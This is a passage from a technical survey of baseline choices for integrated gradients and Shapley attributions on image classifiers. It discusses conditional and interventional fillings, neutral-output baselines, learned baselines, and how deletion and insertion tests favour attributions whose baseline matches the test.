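The modified transformer reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet, against 75.0% for the standard version. The modified ResNet-50 reached 76.3%, against 75.3%, but needs about 60% more computation per image. The penalty can reach zero only if the patch scores add up correctly for every coalition, which means that no patches interact. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the classifier simpler as well as by making the scores more accurate. Simplifying the classifier may be welcome in a new model, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one.

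### Credit for pixels that the model ignores

The last row of the toy table also shows a drawback of filling gaps with likely content. The model without the extra term doesn't use the second patch, but that patch still gets half the credit because the first patch is white whenever the second is. This violates the dummy property, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's y² example, where the unused feature got 11.25.

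In a fairness audit, conditional fillings could lead an auditor to conclude that a model depends on a sensitive feature even when the developer has kept that feature out of the model. Chen and colleagues describe a model that predicts mortality without using body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still give body mass index high importance, because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use.

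The background of a photograph can also receive credit when the classifier ignores it. Suppose a classifier recognises wolves only by their heads, but most wolves in the dataset stand in snow. If hidden regions are filled with plausible content, visible snow makes a wolf's head more likely to appear in the filling, which raises the expected score for "wolf" and gives the snow credit. A developer checking whether the classifier relies on snow would wrongly conclude that it does, whereas a grey filling would give the snow zero credit.

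Attributions computed with a surrogate also credit the snow, and this is correct for the surrogate, because it uses the snow to predict the original classifier's output when the head is hidden. The mistake is to read the map as a description of the original classifier. A classifier trained with missing patches from the start avoids this confusion because there is no second model, though it may still use the snow only when the head is hidden.

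Deleting tokens from an unmodified transformer avoids this problem. A patch that never affects the output, whichever other patches are present, gets an attribution of zero. The drawback is the drift that Covert and colleagues measured when many patches are missing.

### What the model computes and what the pixels reveal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum gave the objection a causal basis in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI* (2020). As Chen and colleagues explain the argument, the relevant intervention changes the numbers that enter the model, not the things in the world they describe. Snow in a photograph is evidence that a wolf is nearby, but writing snow-coloured values into an array doesn't make the rest of the array more likely to show a wolf. To find out what the model does with those values, one should set them and draw the others from the data independently.

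The causal argument supports averaging over training images, as expected gradients does, more directly than it supports using a flat colour. Filling a patch with grey is also an intervention on the input, but the argument gives no reason to choose grey. It also doesn't remove the problem of unrealistic images. In the toy table, random training images give the second model attributions of 11 and −10, and a defender of interventions has to accept these as correct. They are correct in the sense that the model does respond strongly to contrast, even though no real image will trigger that response.

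Chen and colleagues treat the two approaches as answers to different questions, which seems right. Interventions are faithful to the model because they describe how its output depends on its input values. Conditional fillings describe what one can infer about the output from the visible pixels, given how real images look, and so are faithful to the data.

The models max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂) give the same output for every image in the toy dataset. With the average baseline, their attributions for two white patches are (2, 0) and (0, 2), while filling gaps with likely content gives (½, ½) for both models. An engineer who wants to know what will happen when dirt covers the left side of the lens needs the average-baseline attributions, because one model will fail and the other won't. A radiologist who wants to know which parts of a scan carry the evidence behind a prediction has less use for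 them, because which of two identical patches a model relies on is an accident of training.

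## The view that the model should decide what counts as neutral

A flat grey image looks empty to a person, but a model may still respond to it strongly. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) describes a classifier that tells black images from white ones. For that model, a black baseline is a perfect example of one class. Tan separates three meanings of "neutral": uninformative to people, typical of the dataset, and uninformative to the model. Black, zero and random baselines rely on the first meaning, and the average of the training data relies on the second. Before this paper, hardly anyone had proposed a baseline based on the third.

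Integrated gradients comes from the economics of cost sharing, where the obvious baseline is zero demand. Anh (2025) notes that AI models have no truly neutral baseline.

### No image scores zero for every class

The 2017 advice to choose a baseline that scores near zero works for one class at a time. The class probabilities add up to 1, so they can't all be zero, but if the model spreads them roughly evenly over 1,000 classes, each one is close to zero. A baseline that the model classifies as "crossword puzzle" with probability 0.95 also scores near zero for "whale". Distinguishing these two cases requires looking at all the outputs.

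Raw class scores, or logits, don't have to add up to 1, but a logit of zero has no meaning by itself because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Researchers have proposed several outputs as neutral, and each one changes the question that the attributions answer:

| Output on the baseline | Question answered |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every class | Why does the model prefer any class? |
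| A decision threshold | Why is the output on this side of the threshold? |
| The model's average prediction | Why does this prediction differ from the usual one? |
| A high score for a rival class | Why this class and not that one? |

Suppose a classifier separates dogs from cats, and 90% of the training photographs show dogs. If it gives a new photograph a "dog" probability of 0.9, the attributions sum to 0.4 if equal probabilities count as neutral and to 0 if the average prediction does.

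### Equal probability for every class

Tan measures how undecided a model is by the entropy of its class probabilities,

$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

which is highest when all the probabilities are equal. Tan's baseline is the image with the highest entropy. Gradient ascent finds it by repeatedly changing the pixels in whatever direction makes the model less certain, and the same baseline then serves every photograph.

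To see whether this explains the success of simpler baselines, Tan tried flat shades across the whole brightness range on four MNIST networks. No correct attributions exist for real digits, so Tan used a weighted vote of 17 attribution methods as the reference. On two networks, the shade whose attributions agreed best with the vote was close to the shade with the highest entropy, and both were near zero. Tan concludes that zero works when a network happens to be least certain there. On the other two networks, the shade with the highest entropy was far from zero, and the best shade shifted in the same direction, though the two matched less closely. One of these two networks is weak evidence, because Tan made it by adding a constant to the data and adjusting the first layer to compensate, which only changes the shade stored as zero.

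On CIFAR-10, Tan replaced pixels that had high attributions and measured how much less certain a ResNet18 became. Higher scores are better on this test. Integrated gradients scored 0.383 with a zero baseline, 0.445 with the maximum-entropy image and 0.451 with Gaussian noise. The test probably favoured the maximum-entropy baseline because it used that image to replace the pixels, but noise did just as well.

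*FRInGe* also treats equal probabilities as neutral, but it doesn't specify a baseline image. It finds the shortest path from the photograph's class probabilities to equal probabilities, using a standard measure of distance between distributions. It then alters the photograph in small steps so that the predictions roughly follow this path, and adds up the gradients of the class score along the way. The last altered photograph serves as the baseline.

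The attributions add up to the change in score between the photograph and that last picture, even if the model's predictions for the last picture are still far from equal across the classes. On ResNet-50, the final predictions were on average about as uncertain as an even split between 88 of the 1,000 classes. Those runs left out the method's usual limit on the size of each step, and with the limit the predictions tend to end up further from equal.

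More basically, a picture can be neutral for the model and still show the object. In one test, *FRInGe* followed the plain gradient towards equal probabilities. The model became much less certain, but the pictures still looked almost like the original photograph. A nearly unaltered photograph of a whale could therefore count as containing no information if judged only by the model's output. The full method adds penalties for speckled pictures and speckled changes, so it too relies on an idea of what an image should look like.

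With these penalties, *FRInGe* did better than ten other methods on five of six ImageNet networks in a test of whether attribution sizes match changes in the model's confidence. A blur-based method did better in ordinary insertion and deletion tests, perhaps because those tests also used blurring. *FRInGe* took 44 to 319 seconds per image, roughly 5 to 22 times as long as integrated gradients with 300 steps.

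### A baseline on the decision threshold

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* bases its choice of baseline on how people use the model. If a bank refuses a loan whenever the predicted risk of default is above 0.5, an output of exactly 0.5 gives the bank no reason to decide either way. The paper therefore looks for a baseline for which the model outputs 0.5.

Many inputs have an output of 0.5. To choose among them, the paper puts every feature at the same quantile p of its own distribution, counting from the end that lowers the output. For a network with a single layer, where feature j has weight θⱼ, the candidates are

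$$x'_j(p)=\begin{cases}C_j^{-1}(p)&\text{if }\theta_j>0\\[2pt]C_j^{-1}(1-p)&\text{if }\theta_j\le 0\end{cases}$$

Here C⁻¹(p) is the value that a fraction p of the data falls below. The output is lowest at p = 0 and highest at p = 1. If it changes continuously in between, it must pass through the neutral value, so a computer can raise p in small steps until the output reaches that value.

For example, suppose a model turns the contrast x₁ − x₂ between two patches into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(x₁ − x₂)), and each patch varies evenly between −2 (black) and 2 (white). Each candidate baseline has x₁ = 4p − 2 and x₂ = 2 − 4p. With a threshold of 0.5, p is ½ and the baseline is (0, 0), the average colour. With a threshold of 0.9, p is about 0.77 and the baseline is about (1.1, −1.1), an image with just enough contrast to reach the threshold.

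The construction doesn't carry over well to deep image networks. It requires each feature to either always raise the output or always lower it, but a bright pixel can raise a class score in one photograph and lower it in another. For networks with several layers, the paper treats each unit as a small single-layer model and works backwards from the output, which produces a separate baseline for every chain of units from the first hidden layer to the output. Two hidden layers of 100 units each give 10,000 baselines, and five give 10 billion. The proof also assumes that every feature varies continuously, but the corner pixels of MNIST digits are almost always black.

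The paper reports tests of the method only on two-class tabular data. Hentschel (2026) points out in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* that ten classes impose nine conditions at once, and adjusting the single number p can't generally satisfy them all.

### Real images with a neutral prediction

Hentschel keeps the idea of a neutral output but looks for it among real images. The neutral prediction is the model's average output over the training set. The procedure for a classifier is:

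1. Run the model on every training image, and subtract the average logit from each image's logits, which removes the arbitrary constant.
2. Average the results over all images to get the neutral prediction.
3. Find the 100 images whose predictions are closest to it, using a distance that allows for the spread of the outputs and the correlations between them.
4. If the average prediction of these 100 is off to one side, move the centre of the search the other way and pick the nearest 100 again. Keep the set whose average is closest to neutral.
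5. Fill the absent pixels from each of the 100 images in turn and average the outputs.

Averaging over all training images also gives a neutral output, but it does so by mixing, for example, images that are clearly of cats with images that are clearly of dogs, whereas each photograph in Hentschel's sample is close to neutral.

Hentschel tested the procedure on 1,797 handwritten digits of 8 × 8 pixels, with a small network that classified 98% of the test images correctly. The distance from the neutral prediction was 2.13 for a black image, 0.83 for the mean image, 0.27 for 100 random training images and 0.16 for the 100 selected ones. Selection also makes the result repeatable, because the selected set is always the same for a given model and training set. Attributions from two random samples shared only about 92% of their ten highest-scored pixels.

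An accurate classifier is confident about most of its training images, so few may have near-neutral predictions, and those few may be odd, such as badly written digits. Hentschel acknowledges that the search must widen when there are few data near the neutral prediction, and that problems with very many classes may need a simplified version of the output. Selecting baselines this way also doesn't make the coalitions realistic, since they still combine pixels from two different images.

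Even "the average prediction" is ambiguous. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026), which applies the same idea to integrated gradients, averages the probabilities instead of the logits. Suppose a two-class model gives 80% of images a log-odds of 4 and the rest −4. The average log-odds is 2.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.92, but the average probability is 0.79.

On the same digits, using an exactly neutral baseline mattered less than avoiding a black one. When importance was averaged over 540 test images, the pixel scores for the mean image correlated at 0.99 with those for the neutral images, compared with 0.75 for black. Expected gradients, which uses all the training images, also reached 0.99. The maps for single digits differed more, and the mean image and the neutral images gave the same most important pixel for only 59% of the digits. Neither paper tested a flat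 average colour.

### An image of a rival class

The usual way to explain why a classifier read a digit as 0 and not as 6 is to attribute the difference between the two class scores. By linearity, this equals the attributions for "0" minus the attributions for "6". Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020), in *GANMEX*, object that the score for "6" probably stays near zero all the way from a zero baseline to the picture of a 0. The attributions for "6" are then close to zero, and the map explains only the score for "0". In their examples, maps with a zero baseline hardly changed when they chose a different comparison class.

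They use a picture of the rival class as the baseline instead. It should be realistic, close to the original, and a member of the rival class according to the classifier. As a formula, the ideal baseline minimises

$$\lVert x-x'\rVert-\log R(x')-\log f_t(x')$$

where R is the probability that a picture is realistic and f_t is the classifier's probability for the rival class t. Shih and colleagues approximate this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces pictures while another learns to tell them from real ones. They have the classifier itself judge the class of each picture, and add a penalty for straying from the original.

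When the input is an image of a 0 and the rival class is 6, the generated baseline keeps the C-shaped stroke, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. The unchanged pixels get an attribution of zero. The main objection to a flat baseline is that pixels matching its colour also get zero attribution, but the same property is useful here because it leaves out what the two digits have in common.

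Shih and colleagues tested this on photographs made by pasting objects onto background scenes, treating each combination of object and scene as a separate class. If two classes share only the scene, the attributions should fall on the object, and if they share only the object, the attributions should fall on the scene. The table gives the average size of the attributions per pixel in the shared area divided by the average in the area that differs, so lower is better.

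| Baseline for integrated gradients | Objects differ | Scenes differ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.71 | 2.44 |
| Nearest training image of the rival class | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| Random training images of the rival class | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| Generated image of the rival class | 0.46 | 1.03 |

The generated baseline did best in both columns. But when only the scene differed, even its attributions were slightly stronger on the shared object, so it didn't fully isolate the difference.

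Training the generator with the classifier was essential. When Shih and colleagues replaced a digit classifier's weights with random numbers, the maps from their method broke down, as they should. Maps from a generator trained without the classifier stayed much the same, so they can't have described that classifier. The method also needs many images per class, and Shih and colleagues leave open how to make it work with a large number of classes.

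Later methods choose the baseline in other ways. *IG2* (2024) follows gradients from the photograph towards an example of another class, then uses the image it reaches as the baseline and the steps it took as the path. Hentschel suggests using real images on the border between the two classes, where the scores for those classes are equal and higher than all the others. The attributions then explain why the photograph is on one side of the border.

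### Effects of pixels acting together

A neutral output on the baseline fixes only one value in a Shapley calculation, that of the empty coalition. All the others, except that of the full coalition, come from mixtures of the baseline and the photograph. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, judge a baseline by what happens in those mixtures.

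They split the output into effects of groups of features. The effect of a group S is the part of the output that appears only when all its members are present and that no smaller group explains:

$$U_S=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

For two features p and q, the joint effect is v({p, q}) − v({p}) − v({q}) + v(∅). A bird detector might have a joint effect for forehead, eyes and beak that disappears when any of the three is missing. The Shapley value divides each group's effect equally among its members.

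Removing a feature from an image should remove every effect that involves it and create no new ones. Blurring a bird's forehead may leave part of the head's effect in place, and painting the forehead, eyes and beak black may create a black line that the network responds to. Ren and colleagues argue that how realistic the replacement looks doesn't determine whether it is neutral, because an unrealistic colour may have no effect on a particular network.

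Their example is the function f = w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3) at the point (3, 4), where the output is w. They consider (2, 3) the correct baseline because setting either feature to its baseline value makes the output zero. The table compares it with (1, 1), the baseline they consider incorrect, and with a third, (2, 1).

| Baseline | v(∅) | v({p}) | v({q}) | v({p, q}) | Effects of p, q and the pair | Shapley values of p, q |
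|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | w | 0, 0, w | 0.5w, 0.5w |
| (1, 1) | 2w | −2w | −w | w | −4w, −3w, 6w | −w, 0 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | −2w | 0 | w | −2w, 0, 3w | −0.5w, 1.5w |

With the baseline (2, 3), one joint effect accounts for the whole output, and the features share it equally. With (1, 1), the same function seems to contain two separate effects, a larger joint effect, and a starting value of 2w. The last row shows why a neutral output isn't enough. The output is zero on both (2, 1) and (2, 3), but the attributions are quite different.

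Ren and colleagues prove more generally that, for products of this kind, using the wrong baseline value for m features can turn a single joint effect into as many as 2^m effects.

### Testing and learning the baseline

One test of baselines on real images used 20 MNIST digits and 20 CIFAR-10 photographs, each divided into an 8 × 8 grid with random cells masked. The score was the sum of the sizes of all the effects in the masked image, minus the same sum for white noise, with the result divided by the sum for the original image. A low score means that masking removed most of the old effects and created few new ones.

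| Filling | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Likely content given the visible pixels | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

"Mean" here is the mean image, and Ren and colleagues describe the zero filling as black dots. The mean did far better on MNIST, while zero did somewhat better on CIFAR-10. The MNIST result is surprising because black should erase white strokes cleanly. Black cells may instead cut the strokes into pieces that the network treats as new shapes. Samples of 20 images are too small to rank the closer results.

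Finding the baseline with the fewest effects would mean checking every group of pixels, which is impossible for an image. But a wrong baseline tends to break the effect of a large group into effects of small ones, as in the example. Ren and colleagues therefore start from zeros or the mean image, restore a few pixels from a training image, and measure how much the output changes when one more pixel is added. They then adjust the baseline by gradient descent to make these changes smaller. For images, they penalise changes only when at most about a fifth of the features are present. The learned baseline thus keeps the output from changing much until a substantial part of the picture is restored. Its low numbers in the table are partly a result of this training, because the table measures much the same thing.

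Nobody knows the correct baseline for a real photograph, so the learned baselines were also tested on artificial functions with known answers. Across 100 functions whose inputs are either 0 or 1, at least 98% of the learned values were closer to the correct value than to the incorrect one. On a decision tree built for MNIST, the Shapley values were correct for 96.8% of the features with the learned baseline, compared with 93.0% for the zero baseline and 92.9% for the mean.

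### Is the simplest explanation the same as absence?

Ren and colleagues define a feature's absence as the state that triggers the fewest effects. They justify this by Occam's razor, arguing that the simplest account of the model's output is the most likely to reflect how the model works. They also found that white noise triggers far fewer strong effects than ordinary images do, so having few effects is a plausible sign of missing content. However, other kinds of picture can also trigger few effects.

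Judged by how few effects it produces, the photograph itself is a perfect baseline, even though it makes nothing absent. Masking with it leaves the image unchanged, so every effect except the constant starting value is zero. Using one baseline for a whole dataset rules out this solution, but the method also allows a separate baseline for each image.

One of Ren and colleagues' experiments comes close to this case. They began learning the baselines from adversarial images, which are pictures with small changes designed to fool a network, and the baselines moved back towards the original pictures. On one MNIST network, the distance from the original fell from 2.33 to 0.43. They count this as a success because the method removed the tampering, but a baseline that close to the original probably still shows the digit.

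A shared baseline can also give a simple explanation without being an empty image. The edge detector f = max(0, x₁ − x₂) is an example when each patch in the training images is either black (−2) or white (2). With the baseline (−2, 2), restoring one patch alone never changes the output for any training image. The only effect is a joint effect of 4, which occurs when the first patch is white and the second is black. The average and black baselines both produce single-patch effects, so the learning method would select (−2, 2) over them.

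That baseline is an edge facing the other way. It turns this detector off as strongly as possible, but a detector for the opposite edge, max(0, x₂ − x₁), outputs 4 on it. Each patch gets a sensible attribution of 2, the same as with the average baseline. However, these attributions measure how far the image is from the detector's opposite, not what the patches add to an empty picture. A large network contains many detectors with different opposites, so a single learned baseline has to be a compromise between them.

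## What experiments show when baselines are compared

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a large image classifier, so researchers have to test baselines indirectly. They usually delete the pixels with the highest attributions and measure how fast the class score falls. But the test has to replace the deleted pixels with something, so it needs its own baseline, and attributions tend to do best when they use the same baseline as the test. A few experiments avoid this problem by training a model to rely on a feature the experimenters chose, but so far they have mainly been used to compare attribution methods rather than baselines.

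### The deletion test needs its own baseline

A deletion test ranks an image's n features by attribution and replaces them one after another, starting with the highest. Let T with the subscript k be the k highest-scored features, and let x″ be the test baseline, which supplies the replacement values. After k replacements, the model's output is

$$C_k=f\bigl(x_{N\setminus T_k};\,x''_{T_k}\bigr)$$

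These outputs form the deletion curve. The area under it is their average,

$$A=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}C_k$$

and a lower area counts as better. An insertion test runs the other way. It starts from x″ and restores the highest-scored features first, so a higher area is better.

The three-patch example shows the flaw. Its edge detector, f = max(0, x₁ − x₂), outputs 4 on the image (2, −2, 0), and the black baseline gives attributions of 4, 0 and 0. A deletion test therefore replaces patch 1 first. Painting it black drops the output to 0 immediately, so the area is (4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1. Painting it white leaves the output at 4, because the patch is already white. The area is then 2 or 3, depending on which of the two tied patches is replaced next. The table gives the average area over such ties.

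| Attribution baseline | Black test | White test | Average-colour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| White | 2.5 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In every column, the attributions whose baseline matches the test have the lowest area. Someone who ran only the black test would conclude that black is the best baseline.

For a linear model, this advantage is guaranteed. Replacing feature i with x″ᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − x″ᵢ) at that step and every later one, so the area is smallest when the largest drops come first. Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients with baseline x″ give each feature an attribution equal to this drop, so no other ranking can produce a smaller area, whichever colour the test uses.

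Changing the replacement colour can reverse the ranking of pixels. Suppose one pixel has an intensity of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and another has an intensity of 0.2 and a weight of −2. Painting the first black lowers the output by 0.9, while painting the second black raises it by 0.4. Painting the first mid-grey (0.5) lowers the output by 0.4, while painting the second mid-grey lowers it by 0.6, so the second pixel should now rank first.

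Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a similar result for linear models. If the test sets deleted features to zero, the best ranking multiplies each feature's value by its weight, as integrated gradients with a zero baseline does. If the test adds random noise between 0 and 1, each feature rises by ½ on average regardless of its value, so only the weights matter. Because of a sign error, the proof ranks the largest weights first. Raising a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the output falls fastest when the most negative weights go first. With this corrected, the best ranking for the same model still differs between the two tests.

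### Early comparisons

For *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and his co-authors ran deletion tests on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. One version of the test replaced the highest-scored pixels with the mean, and the other blurred them. Attributions that used training images or uniform noise as baselines did better than most others. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test used blurring. The researchers wondered whether a noise baseline would likewise do better in a test that used noise, but left that experiment to others.

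Another test removed a box from each image, centred on the centre of mass of its attribution map. All the baselines scored about the same, only slightly better than random maps. Objects are usually near the middle of a photograph, so even a random map has its centre of mass in roughly the right place.

These tests provide little evidence about the average colour as an attribution baseline, because they used it only to delete pixels. The comparison also used the same number of samples for every baseline, although random baselines converge more slowly.

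Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to tabular data in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*. They tested four attribution methods, including integrated gradients and kernel SHAP, on five datasets, including sensor readings, card fraud and spam. They masked the highest-scored features with random noise and measured the loss in classification accuracy with the F1 score, which accounts for classes of unequal size.

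No baseline was best everywhere. Constant, blurred and Gaussian baselines did well on average, as did baselines drawn from the training data. Uniform noise and the maximum-distance baseline did worst, and often did little or no better than a random ranking. The test also used noise, so a mismatch with the test baseline does not obviously explain why uniform noise did poorly. Haug and colleagues suggest the reason is that uniform values often lie outside the real data. Uniform noise did well on photographs, though, perhaps because a single pixel can plausibly have almost any intensity.

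Haug and his co-authors standardised the continuous features, so a constant baseline of zero set each of them to its own mean, just as the mean image does for each pixel. The good result for this baseline therefore doesn't show that one average across all features would work, or help in choosing between black and grey.

### Five baselines under five tests

In July 2026, Schut and colleagues published the comparison that the 2020 article had called for. They took one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and explained ResNet50's predictions with five baselines: black, white, zero (the average colour), uniform noise, and a blurred copy of the photograph (blur width 25 pixels). They then ran deletion tests on every set of attributions, using each of the five baselines in turn as the test baseline. They excluded one or two photographs per test because the model's output was no higher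 on them than on the test baseline.

Each cell below gives two areas, first for their fast approximation of Baseline Shapley and then for integrated gradients. Lower is better.

| Attribution baseline | Black test | White test | Zero test | Noise test | Blur test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.011 / 0.031 | 0.183 / 0.080 | 0.128 / 0.114 | 0.055 / 0.063 | 0.160 / 0.146 |
| White | 0.172 / 0.089 | 0.011 / 0.028 | 0.097 / 0.103 | 0.027 / 0.056 | 0.120 / 0.131 |
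| Zero | 0.090 / 0.077 | 0.070 / 0.057 | 0.014 / 0.060 | 0.013 / 0.045 | 0.035 / 0.092 |
| Noise | 0.046 / 0.050 | 0.020 / 0.028 | 0.018 / 0.049 | 0.005 / 0.009 | 0.037 / 0.076 |
| Blur | 0.074 / 0.057 | 0.060 / 0.043 | 0.027 / 0.068 | 0.017 / 0.039 | 0.016 / 0.071 |

On every test, the Shapley method with the matching baseline had the lowest area. With the zero baseline, it scored 0.014 on the zero test but 0.090 on the black test. Matching probably helps because Baseline Shapley and the deletion test both run the network on photographs in which some colour values come from the baseline. When the baselines match, the attributions measure how the model responds to the same replacements that the test makes.

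Integrated gradients gains less from matching the baseline to the test, because it fades the whole image at once without combining original pixels from some regions with baseline pixels from others. On the zero test, it did best with the noise baseline (0.049, compared with 0.060 for the zero baseline).

The choice of test can reverse the ranking of the two methods. With a zero baseline, the Shapley method does better on the zero test, where its area is less than a quarter of integrated gradients' area, but integrated gradients does better on the black test, with an area of 0.077 compared with 0.090. Over the 20 combinations in which the two baselines differ, the Shapley method does better in 12 and integrated gradients in 8.

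It is fairer to compare two baselines using only the tests that match neither, since the diagonal of the table can't show which is better. For black and the average colour, those are the white, noise and blur tests. With the Shapley method, the average colour does better on all three, scoring 0.070, 0.013 and 0.035 against 0.183, 0.055 and 0.160 for black. Integrated gradients also does better with the average colour on all three. This is the clearest experimental evidence that the average colour is a better default than black for photographs, though it comes from a single network.

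Noise also does better than the average colour in the same comparison. On the black and white tests, the Shapley method scores 0.046 and 0.020 with noise, against 0.090 and 0.070 with the average colour. On the blur test, the two are about equal. Noise does reasonably well on every test, possibly because it has no single colour that the attributions could be blind to. With the noise baseline, both methods score lowest on the noise test, which answers the question from 2020.

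Small differences between cells mean little because the areas vary widely between photographs. For the Shapley method with a zero baseline and a black test, the areas for the middle 90% of photographs ranged from 0.002 to 0.311.

One photograph that Schut and co-authors explained shows a toucan with a black region and an almost white one. The model gave "toucan" a probability below 0.5% on all five baselines, so each passes the usual check that a baseline should score near zero. Yet with both methods, the attribution maps looked different for each baseline, as in the three-patch example.

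### How much of the fall comes from the damage

Schut et al. also ran the zero test with a random ranking of the colour values. On ResNet50, the random ranking's area was 0.160, not much higher than the 0.128 of Shapley attributions with a black baseline. On a vision transformer, it was 0.514. Deleting scattered colour values covers the picture in speckles, and ResNet50's predictions seem to collapse quickly whatever the speckles hide. This is probably the missingness bias described in an earlier section, so a fast fall on ResNet50 is only partly due to the loss of important evidence.

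The bias also puts methods that score whole regions at a disadvantage, since deleting a region damages the rest of the picture less than scattered deletions do. XRAI, the region method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, scored about the same as a random ranking on ResNet50. Schut and his co-authors ran it once with its usual pair of black and white baselines and once with the zero baseline:

| Network | Black and white | Zero | Random ranking |
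|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, Fashion MNIST | 0.377 | 0.301 | 0.537 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.160 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.388 | 0.379 | 0.514 |

Although the zero test should favour the zero baseline, the two versions score nearly the same on the ImageNet networks. This suggests that the baseline matters less when a method averages its scores over regions, or that the test can't detect the difference.

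### Rankings of attribution methods

The test baseline also affects comparisons that aren't meant to study baselines. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated the deletion test with 11 fillings, including zero, the dataset's average colour, its median colour, the image's own average colour, several kinds of noise, and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed so much between fillings that a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing the right one. Rankings on a vision transformer were similarly unstable.

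Insertion tests gave steadier rankings on ResNet50, but Picard and his co-authors don't think this makes them more reliable. They measured how unusual each test image was for the network by comparing the network's internal representation of it with that of the nearest training image. In insertion tests, about 80% of the score came from off-distribution images. The test starts from an image made entirely of baseline pixels, so it favours whichever method reaches images the network recognises in the fewest steps, which may have little to do with the baseline's colour.

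In deletion tests, by contrast, the output is high mainly at the start, when most of the photograph is intact, so most of the score comes from fairly normal images. This makes the test more realistic, but it also covers a narrower range than Shapley values, which give equal weight to every coalition size, including the small coalitions that contribute little to the area under a deletion curve.

Some researchers subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, hoping the distortions will cancel out. Picard and his co-authors tried this with 12 methods and 10 fillings, and the rankings still depended on the filling.

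### Removing information without leaving the data

Every test has to fill the deleted pixels with something. Picard and his co-authors wanted a filling that removes the information in those pixels while keeping the picture close to the training images. They measured removal by how far the class scores shrank overall, and closeness by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. None of the existing fillings did well on both, since those that removed more information also moved the picture further from the training images.

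They also ran ResNet50V2, a later version of ResNet50, on pictures that contained only a baseline. An empty picture should give every class nearly the same score, but the network confidently predicted a class for most of the baselines. This doesn't contradict the toucan result, which concerns only one class's score.

Inpainting has a different problem, which is that the deletion test can measure the inpainting model as much as the attributions. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, the attributions will mark the snow for deletion, and an inpainting model will probably fill the gap with more snow. The class score then stays high even though the attributions were right. In another example, a random ranking and a more structured one led to nearly the same repaired picture, so they would have received similar deletion scores.

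Their own proposal is a single baseline image for each network. They take the average strength of each spatial frequency in the training images, which fixes how much coarse and fine detail the picture has, and then adjust where that detail falls until the network's last hidden layer is as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_{\varphi}\,\bigl\lVert f_\ell\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2$$

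Here r holds the strengths of the frequencies and φ their phases, 𝓕⁻¹ turns them into an image, and f_ℓ is the network up to its last hidden layer. If that layer's output is exactly zero, the class scores equal the final layer's constants. The resulting images differed greatly between nine networks, which supports the view that what counts as an empty image depends on the model.

This baseline offered a better trade-off than the others. But the search directly minimises the activations behind the class scores, so its good result for information removal is partly due to how it was made, much as it was for the learned baselines of Ren and colleagues. Picard and his co-authors also developed the image to fill in removed regions during tests. Its performance there doesn't show that it would give more accurate Shapley values than the average colour.

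### Zero, mean and blur in one table

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, published in May 2026, compares three baselines on ResNet18. The attribution methods tested include plain integrated gradients, the paper's own method, and guided integrated gradients, which at each step changes the features with the smallest slopes first. The score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better.

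| Method | Zero | Mean | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Taken at face value, the first row is strong evidence for the mean over zero, but "zero" can't mean zero after normalisation if "mean" means the average colour of ImageNet. Those two baselines are the same picture and would get the same score.

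The paper describes its default baseline as a "black image (zero tensor)". A zero tensor is black if the network normalises its own input, and the table then compares black with the mean colour. But the published code fills an array of the input's size with zeros, which gives the mean colour if the photograph has already been normalised. In that case, the "per-channel mean image" is probably the photograph's own average colour.

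The baseline is more likely to be black, since that is the one given in the text. If so, replacing black with the mean colour raises the score of plain integrated gradients by 0.116. This fits the results of Schut et al., in which the mean colour beat black on every test that matched neither baseline.

In the other rows, blur is the best baseline for plain integrated gradients, the mean for the guided version and zero for the spectral one, so these rows don't support a general preference for the mean. The spectral method uses zero by default, so its settings may suit that baseline. The fillings used in the insertion and deletion tests may also have favoured one baseline, as they did in the other experiments.

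### Retraining the network

Retraining the network can make the filling less disruptive, because the filling is then part of the training data. The RemOve And Retrain test (ROAR) replaces the highest-scored pixels in every training and test image with the filling, trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If accuracy falls sharply, the deleted pixels probably held information that the network couldn't get from the rest of the image.

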